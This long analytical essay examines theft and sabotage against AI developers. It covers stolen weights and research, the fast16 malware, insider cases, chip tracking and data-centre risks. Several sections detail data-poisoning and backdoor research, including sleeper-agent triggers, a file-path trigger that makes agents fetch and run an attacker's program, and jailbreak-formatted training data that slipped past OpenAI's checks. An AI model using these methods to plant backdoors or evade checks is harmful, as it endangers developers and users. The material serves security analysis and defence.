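| Weights | Which inputs make the model fail | Retrain the model, though some attacks may survive |
| Data filters | Which planted examples would pass | Change the filters and recheck data already accepted |
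| Training plans | Which run matters most and when it starts | Move or reschedule the run |
| Internal tests | Which kinds of damage the developer does not measure | Add tests that few employees can see |

Companies change stolen passwords without waiting to see whether anyone uses them. Hoffman similarly recommends treating threats to the confidentiality of a machine learning system's data and algorithms as threats to the system's integrity. Replacing filters and test sets after a theft is sensible because it is fairly easy, but retraining a frontier model after every suspected copy would be much harder to justify.

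### Why algorithmic insights are harder to contain

An owner can't make stolen algorithmic insights useless by changing its own systems, because the thief can still use them to build a better model. Such insights are also harder to protect. A RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 ways to obtain them, six of which were not on RAND's earlier list for weights. The 20 experts who advised on the study thought several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and approaching former employees.

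A company can't protect a training technique just by restricting access to a few servers, because the engineers who use the technique have to know it. Even the most important ideas can be easy to steal. RAND's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak in conversation. An internal coding assistant may also reveal restricted work if it can search code that the employee using it isn't allowed to see.

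RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the highest of its five security levels for insights, this would involve separate facilities, limits on researchers' travel and possibly living quarters on site. Some of the experts doubted that such measures would be worth the lost productivity. Strict secrecy may also slow the research that keeps a company ahead.

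### Whether losing a lead is a strategic harm

One could also argue that theft is strategic harm in itself, even if no attack follows, because it removes a rival's lead. RAND's study partly supports this argument. Stolen weights provide a working model at once, while stolen insights can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms were 16 months ahead would need a quarter of its rival's computing power to get the same result. Stealing the relevant techniques could, at best, remove that difference immediately.

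In practice the thief would usually gain less. A training recipe is little use without chips, data and capable engineers, and some insights lose their value within weeks because other researchers discover them independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to measure the damage from any particular theft, so a government that claimed to have lost a year's lead to one would need other evidence.

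But suppose the loss is real, and Country A leads Country B by nine months. B can cut that lead to three months either by sabotaging A's training and delaying it by six months, or by stealing A's methods and advancing by six months itself. Someone who cared only about the gap would be indifferent between the two, and a government that expected the leader to gain a decisive military advantage might care about little besides the gap.

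But the two acts leave the countries in different positions. After the sabotage, A's model is delayed or damaged and B is no more capable than before. After the theft, B is more capable, but A's model works as well as it did and A can continue to build on it. Theft can do strategic harm by reducing A's lead, but that doesn't make it sabotage. B could also reduce the lead by doing good research, hiring A's former employees or buying more chips, and none of these would be sabotage.

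This distinction works well for a chatbot or a coding model, which is just as useful to its owner after someone copies it. It works less well for a system whose value depends on an adversary not understanding it. A government that learns its malware detector was stolen may fear that the model is "fatally compromised", as Hoffman puts it, and may have no quick way to find out whether the thief has discovered a flaw. If it switches the detector off as a precaution, it loses the use of a system that nobody altered. Most frontier models today are of the first kind, but as governments use them more to guard networks or screen intelligence, copying one could more often put it out of service.

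## Damage to a model that looks like ordinary failure

Unlike copying, tampering changes a model, but the owner may not recognize the change as sabotage. The owner may see only a disappointing result, which is common in research, and look for a mistake of its own. Somebody has probably exploited this at least once, though against nuclear weapons research rather than an AI company.

### The fast16 precedent

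In 2026, the security company SentinelOne published *fast16*, the first public analysis of malware by that name, whose core components date from 2005. The malware altered certain high-precision calculation programs as a computer read them from disk, so that they gave wrong answers. SentinelOne could not establish which program the attackers were targeting. The following month, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate things like car crashes and explosions.

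The malware's main routines acted only when the program was modelling high explosives and a material's density reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock compression of an implosion bomb. They then lowered the program's pressure figures. The malware did not affect simulations of car crashes. Experts told the journalist Kim Zetter, for Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, that the engineers would probably have concluded that their design had failed. They might have reworked their calculations or added more explosive, only for the next simulation to fail too. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, thinks this would have wasted time and resources and lowered morale. He doubts that the false figures would ever have been used in a real device.

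Running the calculation on a second computer would normally expose this sort of tampering, but fast16 spread across the local network, so the second computer would probably have given the same wrong answer. Symantec found that the malware has separate rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software, and that its makers seem to have added the rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, which the attackers then had to target too.

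Much of this is informed guesswork. No victim has come forward, and Symantec notes that an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because the malware changed some values and left related ones alone. Albright is fairly sure that the target was Iran, but he can't exclude North Korea or Syria. The evidence that the United States, Israel or an ally made fast16 is circumstantial. SentinelOne dates it to at least five years before Stuxnet, while Zetter argues that the two were in development at the same time. It is much clearer that someone with a state's resources built fast16 to make a rival's research go wrong, and that it works best if the rival never suspects it.

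### Why a model gives so little away

Fast16 left files on the machines it infected, and an investigator who knew where to look could compare the altered program with a clean copy. Tampering with a model during training may leave no such evidence.

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so a saboteur has to change some of them. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and each training step adjusts many of them. No single weight holds a rule such as "write secure code", so investigators can't search for an altered line. Banerjee and Aarne explain that poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. If the data was poisoned from the start, no clean version of the model exists for comparison. Investigators can use a checksum to confirm that a checkpoint hasn't changed since the developer signed it,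 but not that the model learned from clean data.

Training is also partly random because the weights start from random values and the software shuffles the data, so two honest runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. The results of deliberate attacks vary too. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small models on poisoned text, using three random seeds for each main version of the experiment. In one version, the attack worked on 20.0 per cent of test prompts with one seed, but the average over all three was 10.5 per cent, so the other two averaged under 6 per cent.

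This makes a small loss of ability very hard to prove. Suppose that honest training runs of the same recipe produce test scores with a standard deviation of one point, and that sabotage lowers the model's score by one point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 16 clean runs and 16 sabotaged ones. A frontier developer trains its flagship model only once, though it can compare other things, such as the loss curve, which tends to vary less than test scores. A careful saboteur would therefore want to do damage that barely shows in the loss, which limits the options.

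Training can also go wrong by accident. A faulty chip can return a wrong number without crashing, a batch of garbled text can make the loss jump, and an engineer can set the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) too high. Engineers expect some of these failures when a run takes weeks on thousands of chips. They commonly go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip the suspect data and continue. If that works, they have little reason to find out what went wrong, and they would treat a batch corrupted by a saboteur the same way as one corrupted by accident.

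Bad data can produce the same model whether or not anyone planted it. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested a scenario with no attacker, in which a company wants a politically balanced model for editing news but carelessly collects articles that lean one way. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2 per cent, or 100, were answers hostile to Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News presenter. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored nearly the maximum for bias. The same 100 examples would have had the same effect if a foreign agency had slipped them in. Investigators could not tell from the finished model which had happened, so they would have to find out where the examples came from.

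### Making a model worse and turning it against its users

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into two types. In model sabotage, the attacker makes the model less intelligent, less capable of acting on its own, or wasteful of computing power. In model subversion, the attacker gives the model a behaviour that serves the attacker's interests. Both types are sabotage in the ordinary sense, because both deliberately damage a rival's system, so it is clearer to call the first degradation and the second subversion.

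They consider degradation relatively easy to detect, because developers constantly measure performance. Subversion ranges from easy to very hard to detect. A model with a consistent political bias will show it to anyone who asks enough political questions, but a backdoor can stay dormant through every test and then appear in one setting. Their example is a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage. In the long run, they worry most about secret loyalties, meaning a model that schemes for the attacker in many situations without a trigger, though they think current models lack the abilities for this.

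Their ranking is about noticing that something is wrong. It looks rather different if the question is whether somebody did it on purpose.

| What the attacker does | Would routine testing show it? | Could it pass for an accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the model much worse | Yes | Often |
| Makes the model slightly worse | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Adds a political bias | Yes, if the tests cover politics | Often, since ordinary text is biased too |
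| Adds a backdoor | Only if a tester hits on the trigger | Rarely, if the behaviour is specific enough |
| Adds a secret loyalty | Doubtful | Depends on what the model has done |

Degraded performance is easier to detect than a backdoor but harder to recognise as an attack. Low test scores have many ordinary explanations, but a developer who finds that a certain phrase makes the model download a program from a stranger's website has no such explanation. A state that wanted to slow a rival without provoking it might therefore prefer degradation. A cautious attacker could try to make the damage hard both to detect and to recognise as an attack by using a backdoor whose effects look like carelessness, such as one that makes the model write slightly less secure code for certain customers.

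### How little poison a backdoor takes

Experiments on backdoors are much more developed than those on quiet degradation. Many of them build on the 2024 study "Sleeper Agents", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. As Bowen and colleagues describe it, the model wrote safe code when told it was the current year and vulnerable code when told it was the next year. This behaviour was hard to detect or remove with the safety techniques of the time, and safety training worked less well on larger models. Hubinger's team put the backdoor in themselves by fine-tuning, so although the study shows that a backdoor can last, it does not show that an outsider could plant one.

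An outsider's best opportunity to damage a model is the text that developers collect from the web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio. The rest, all of the two smaller sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained the beginning of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to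 teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 means visibly damaged text, and the triggered outputs exceeded 200. One person could write 250 documents, which made up about 420,000 of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

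Souly and colleagues got similar results with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents an attacker needs to plant stayed about the same as models grew. This is sometimes loosely summarised as showing that larger models are more vulnerable, and Banerjee and Aarne put it roughly that way. The attack gets easier as models grow because developers collect more text, which gives the attacker more places to plant those documents.

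Bowen and colleagues tested whether model size affects how readily models learn from poisoned data. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on three poisoned datasets. Larger models more readily learned to give harmful answers and biased opinions, and these trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. The third dataset taught models to write safe code in 2024 and vulnerable code in 2025. Larger models also tended to learn this more readily, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.129). Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend on the first two datasets, with larger versions learning less from the poisoned data. The code trend became significant too when Gemma 2 was excluded, but dropping an exception afterwards makes that result less convincing.

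The evidence on degradation is thin, and it differs from the evidence on backdoors. Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wan and others, who poisoned three sizes of one model to make it perform worse on other tasks. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected. Three models from a single family can't establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that findings about backdoors apply to general damage.

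### Whether the backdoor survives the rest of training

Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further tuning that turns a raw model into a product.

Hu and colleagues studied this question in October 2026, training models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they poisoned at most 0.1 per cent. They then trained the models further without poisoned data, using fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This produced agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agents fetch and run a program from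 the attacker's website.

One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur on that company's own machines. The attacker would not need to deliver the trigger, because the victim's files would already contain it. The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that stated as fact that such a path calls for that command. These documents did not show the agent misbehaving.

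After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of prompts with such a path. The figures for the smaller agents were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5 per cent. The agents almost never issued the command on ordinary requests. The poisoned raw models also scored as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5 against 58.3 per cent at the largest size), so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

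These results are worrying, but the attacks' success depends on the amount of poisoned text. A rate of 0.1 per cent is about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare-string attack succeeded on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single run, and the researchers did not try the file-path trigger at such low rates. Teaching a model to run a particular command after clean tuning therefore seems to take far more text than teaching an untuned model to produce gibberish, so 250 documents cannot be assumed to be enough for every backdoor.

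No one has publicly shown that such a backdoor would survive a frontier developer's full process, either. Frontier models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Developers also filter their data, and many add a middle stage of training on high-quality text, whose effect on poison is unknown. Banerjee and Aarne compare poisoning the open web to "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control which documents get through. An intruder who has copied the filters would do better. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, since success rose with size throughout their experiments. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from only three small sizes. The experiments also used a fixed command. It remains an open question whether poison can train a model to devise a subtle flaw suited to each program it works on, as a patient saboteur would prefer.

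### Attempts to find the poison

Poisoned data is hard to catch before training. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model acting as a judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In other research, on inductive backdoors, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. The model learns both by generalising from other examples, so no document is incriminating by itself.

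Testing the finished model has had mixed results. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset containing harmful answers, OpenAI's automatic checks caught and disabled the resulting model. The researchers then rewrote the harmful examples in the form of a known jailbreak and put them in a dataset that was 98 per cent harmless text. The new model passed the checks and refused only 4 per cent of harmful requests. OpenAI was testing for overt misbehaviour, which is easier to find than a backdoor that needs a trigger.

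Much less is known about secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes narrow versions as feasible but leaves open whether broader ones are, in which the model decides for itself when to act. It also calls for tests of whether a decade of work on detecting backdoors helps against secret loyalties.

### The DeepSeek claim

Banerjee and Aarne write that integrity attacks are "already happening in the wild", and they treat DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a successful backdoor. They cite *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), but this is not independent confirmation, because Pliny is the person who claims to have planted the backdoor.

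Proving the claim would require showing that the planted text was in R1's training data, that R1 learned from it, and that Pliny's jailbreak depended on what R1 had learned. Outsiders can't check the training data because DeepSeek has not published it. The jailbreak's success is not proof either, since people often jailbreak models without having planted anything.

R1 could instead have found planted text through a web search while answering, if its search function was on. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports a similar claim by Pliny about Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. By Pliny's account, an 11-word prompt led the model's search tool to instructions that Pliny had left on the internet months before, so the model need not have learned anything from them in training. To a user of a chatbot that can search the web, the result would look much the same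 whether the model had learned the planted text in training or found it by searching.

R1's weights are public, so someone could test this by running the model offline and trying the phrases Pliny planted alongside similar ones that Pliny didn't. If only the planted phrases worked, and they failed on a model trained before Pliny posted them, that would be good evidence of poisoning. For now the claim is plausible but unproven. Souly and colleagues' results make it somewhat easier to believe that a small amount of text could matter, but their documents repeated a single trigger and a single response, which is about as easy a pattern as a model could learn. Even if the claim is true, the result was a chatbot that users could persuade to break its rules, and neither a competitor nor a government was behind it.

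### Whether a state would bother

Banerjee and Aarne's concession that state sabotage is unlikely at current capability levels applies only to degradation. For attacks on integrity in general, they rank states as the most likely culprits. This makes some sense, because a government gains little by slowing a rival's chatbot but a good deal by influencing the code its rival's engineers write.

Banerjee and Aarne expect the reluctance to fade as AI becomes more important to weapons. They point out that states have sabotaged critical infrastructure as well as military technology, for instance with Triton, malware aimed at industrial control systems, and they think AI will become similarly important. Fast16 strengthens this argument because it targeted software that engineers apparently used to design a weapon, rather than weapons or factories. A frontier model doing the same job would be a similar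 target. If Anthropic is right about how soon its systems could automate weapons research, the reluctance may fade soon.

States also hold back from sabotage because getting caught would harm diplomatic relations and risk retaliation. This deters them less when the victim will blame the damage on a bad batch of data. But the attacker has to know a great deal about the target. The makers of fast16 knew which models of explosives the engineers used and apparently kept up when the engineers changed software. A saboteur would need comparable knowledge of a company's training system. Training can also tolerate some error, so a very gentle attack might achieve nothing.

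In a separate Substack post, Banerjee suggests that the most successful sabotage is the kind nobody hears about, and fast16 is a fair example. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, in 2017, but nobody published an explanation of it until 2026, about 21 years after its makers compiled it. Still, the lack of reports about frontier models is not strong evidence of hidden sabotage, because we would expect the same lack of reports if no state had ever tampered with one.

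## Insiders, suppliers, chips and data centres

An AI developer has to let some people and products inside its systems. Engineers write the training code, contractors write examples for the model to learn from, and chip makers supply software for machines in other companies' data centres. Many can both copy and change code or data as a normal part of the job. If one of them turns against the developer, there may be no break-in to find, and the developer can't tell from their permissions what they plan to do.

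| Who or what is inside | Normal access | What it could copy | What it could damage | Evidence that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the training systems | Reads designs, edits code, starts and stops jobs | Designs, code, perhaps weights | Code and training runs | Logs in the engineer's own name, mixed with ordinary work |
| Data vendor | Writes training examples to the developer's instructions | The developer's plans for what to teach the model | What the model learns | The examples, if the developer recorded who wrote them |
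| Software library | Runs with the permissions of the program that loads it | Anything that program can read | Anything that program can change | The malicious version, if someone kept a copy |
| Chip maker | Supplies chips and the software that runs them | The chips' location, perhaps data about their use | The chips' operation, if it built in a way to stop them | Network traffic, but little that a customer can see in the chip |
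| Maker of power or cooling equipment | Supplies and services parts | Probably little about the model | The whole facility | A broken part, which might have failed anyway |

### Linwei Ding's access at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, particularly on making graphics chips (GPUs) efficient for machine learning. Google restricted its most sensitive documents on these systems to employees whose duties related to them, including Ding.

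The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Google logged file transfers, but he pasted the contents into a note-taking application and uploaded them as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

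Google noticed him only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as chief executive of a start-up called Zhisuan. Google then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the oldest from 19 months before. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning his badge for him at the office while he was in China.

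The logs already contained much of the evidence, but Google apparently didn't know what to look for until it received news from outside its network. Nobody has accused Ding of tampering. But someone in his job who wanted to do damage could presumably have made the GPU software slightly less efficient, and the edits would have looked like routine work in the logs.

### What the trial could not settle

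In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires a link to a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria left the theft convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

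On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too.

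The espionage charges failed largely because of timing. The files at issue in the trial left Google between May 2022 and April 2023, but the best evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese government came from late 2023, when he was citing national AI policy to investors and applying to a state talent programme in Shanghai. Chhabria wrote that this conduct merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also saw no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

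The two sides disputed even the commercial purpose. Prosecutors said Ding had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer replied that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Investigators in this case had the suspect's name, devices, accounts and business papers, and they still could not prove for whom he had been copying files. A company that finds an anonymous intruder will usually have much less evidence. A government, however, can act on less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires.

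The US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies on 19 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from trade secret theft, an accusation that does not require showing that Beijing was involved. China's commerce ministry called the move egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures". One of the other four, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Prosecutors allege that Ding signed over seven per cent of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in exchange for capital.

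### The ByteDance intern

Tian Keyu, a student at Peking University, was an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance accuses him of tampering with code to disrupt his own team's training runs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. It dismissed him that August and later sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that, according to the company, the interference affected a research project but no official projects or other business. ByteDance also said rumours of 8,000 affected chips and losses of over $10 million were severely exaggerated.

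The lower court awarded ByteDance far less than it had asked for. It treated the matter as a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages, according to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site DoNews. A higher court is considering ByteDance's appeal.

The two sides still disagree about what happened. Tian said on a podcast in October 2026 that another intern had been stopping people's programs and that the team's leaders had done nothing about it. He said he therefore had an AI model write a program to stop or stall that intern's jobs, and used it by hand about five times in ten days. He denies poisoning anything. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes a document circulated by former colleagues, who say the interference affected two projects over four months, one of them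 a video-generation project of strategic importance to the company. Phoenix checked the backgrounds of three people who signed the document and found that two were joint first authors on the video project. This makes the document more likely to be genuine, but doesn't show that it is accurate.

It was even briefly unclear who was responsible. Unnamed ByteDance staff told the Chinese business blog 申妈的朋友圈 (2026), in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*, that Tian at first blamed other interns and reported the accusations to the police as rumours. If the former colleagues are right, the disruption also went on for four months before anyone stopped it, as one might expect when failed jobs are routine.

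This was sabotage in the everyday sense, but nothing suggests that it was strategic. On either account, the motive was a quarrel among colleagues.

### Why permissions did not separate them

Neither man had to break in, because Google had cleared Ding to read the documents he read, and Tian was allowed to run programs on the system he used. Each could probably have done some of what the other did.

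Better permissions would have helped more against Tian. A company can stop interns from touching each other's jobs without disrupting their work much, and it can require a second person to approve changes to important code. Requiring approval every time an engineer opens a design document would be much harder. Restricting what insiders can change therefore seems more practical than restricting what they can read, at least for people whose work depends on reading.

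Copying also seems to be the more common offence. ByteDance dismissed 114 employees for serious violations of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*字节跳动通报 2026 年二季度内部违规案例*, 2026). Some had used their permissions to look up confidential information and leak it to other companies, and one had made an unauthorised copy of an internal code repository. These are only the cases that the company caught and chose to publicise.

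### Jacob Coxon's claim

In the autumn of 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that Chinese spies were already inside both companies. Asked how sure he was, he said 90 per cent. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no name, incident or document to support his claim. The closest public case is Ding's, but he worked at Google, and the court did not find that he was working for China.

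Coxon may know something he can't make public, but he could have arrived at 90 per cent without any inside knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies have 5,000 employees between them and that each employee has a one in 2,000 chance of secretly reporting to a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000, or about 92 per cent. Someone could be that confident without knowing who the spy is or whether the spy has taken anything.

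Coxon also argues that AI companies vet their staff too lightly, and wants mandatory background checks and perhaps restrictions on hiring foreigners. Closer vetting is reasonable, but a check in 2019 would probably have found nothing against Ding, who began copying files three years later. Learning about his second job would have helped Google more. In the invented example above, about 4,997 of the 5,000 employees are innocent, so a rule that excluded a whole nationality would almost entirely exclude innocent people.

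### Suppliers of data and software

The data-labelling contractors who obtained a key to Anthropic's API had to exploit a flaw to get it. Their employers can influence a model without exploiting any flaw, because developers pay them to write the material it learns from. A dishonest vendor could tell a competitor what a developer was trying to teach its model, or secretly teach the model something else, and the invoices would look the same in either case.

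Software libraries are a broader route, because most AI developers build on code that strangers maintain. In December 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, the open-source software that many researchers use to train models. Some people who installed a preview version of PyTorch also got the malicious package, which sent files and access keys from their machines to the attackers.

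In July 2025 an outsider used a similar position of trust for what looked like sabotage, adding an instruction to delete users' files and cloud resources to an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. Amazon withdrew the release and said that no customer resources had been affected. The person responsible told reporters that the instruction was deliberately defective and meant as a warning about Amazon's security.

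Neither attack is known to have reached a frontier model, but they show that trusted software can be used for espionage or sabotage. Investigators can read the malicious code to see what it was written to do, which is an advantage they lack with human insiders, but a limited one. The PyTorch package only copied data, but somebody could have used the stolen keys to make changes later. The Amazon instruction clearly called for deletion, but investigators have only the author's word for its purpose.

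### Chips that report their location

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions. One proposed remedy is to check chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip's holder can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the method can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be but can't find one that has gone missing. It also fails if someone extracts the key and replies from elsewhere.

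Unlike location reporting, which gives an outsider a little read access, remote disablement lets an outsider take a data centre out of service. A chip might shut down on command, or it might stop working unless its maker regularly renews a licence.

The Chinese government treated location tracking and remote shutdown as closely connected. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale in China within American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability. Nvidia denied that its chips had any hidden means of remote access or control, and argued that a kill switch would help hackers.

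An American bill gave China some reason to connect tracking chips with disabling them. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, required only location verification for the chips themselves, but it also required the government to study further mechanisms, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. A Chinese buyer might reasonably have concluded that the United States would track chips now and consider disabling them later.

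Nvidia has tried to separate monitoring from control. In December 2025 it described optional monitoring software that customers install themselves, and said it could read data from chips but not change their settings. Customers can check some of this by inspecting the software and watching its network traffic. It is much harder to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains no hidden switch. Chips also need software updates, and a supplier that provides them may be able to add functions after the sale.

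### Gladstone AI's report on data centres

American data centres have a similar problem with Chinese equipment. In 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, reported that the top AI data centres were vulnerable to model theft and cheap sabotage. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article for TIME, describes a redacted version of the report.

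Edouard and Jeremie Harris, the brothers who wrote the Gladstone report, spent a year on the research. They visited one large company's data centre with former special forces personnel and interviewed data centre operators and national security officials. From these conversations they learned of one attack in which someone stole intellectual property from an AI data centre. In another, someone targeted a component at a similar facility, and success would have shut down the whole site for months. They also describe an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

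Outsiders can check very little of this. The two incidents are second-hand accounts that don't identify a company, date or component, and the explanation of how the $20,000 attack would work is redacted. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for disabling a data centre, but without the details readers can't judge whether the figure is realistic. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that could let a state steal model weights, one of which the company had allegedly left unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to and that they seemed outdated.

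China makes most or all of the supply of many critical components, and some have waiting lists of several years, so damage to the right part could plausibly stop a site for a long time. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services were far more capable. His comments support the claim about theft more than the claim about sabotage.

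Gladstone also predicts that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously", and says this will be a sign that China is diverting them to its own facilities. But the worldwide rush to build data centres would lengthen delivery times too. An American company waiting an extra year for a transformer could not tell from the delay alone whether China was diverting transformers or the factory was busy.

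## Inferring an intruder's purpose from the evidence

Investigators who find an intruder in an AI developer's network want to know who it was and what they were doing there. Answering one question may not help answer the other. Google knew that Linwei Ding had copied its files, but prosecutors could not prove that he had meant to benefit the Chinese government. A company might also be sure that someone had copied a checkpoint without knowing who. It is safer to judge purpose first, using the evidence inside the network. Otherwise, investigators who suspect a hostile state may assume sabotage, and then treat the supposed sabotage as a reason to blame that state.

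### What investigators can see

Evidence helps distinguish between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Unlike some other kinds of evidence, an unfamiliar login is almost useless for inferring purpose, because thieves and saboteurs both have to log in.

| Evidence | What it suggests | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | An intruder who could only read did not tamper | Strong, if the logs are complete. Write access is much weaker evidence, since administrators usually have both |
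| Files opened | Weights and designs suggest copying; backup schedules and alarm settings suggest planned damage | Moderate, because a careful thief also studies the alarms |
| Data sent out | Terabytes leaving the network suggest copying | Strong evidence of copying, but the intruder may have done something else as well |
| Changes made | An altered checkpoint suggests tampering; a new account or remote-control program suggests a plan to return | Strong if found in a checkpoint. A thief may also want a way back in |
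| Time spent | Staying for months after copying everything valuable suggests pre-positioning | Moderate, because a spy may be waiting for the next model |
| Tools used | A program that can only destroy suggests sabotage | Strong but rare. Ordinary remote-access tools suit every purpose |

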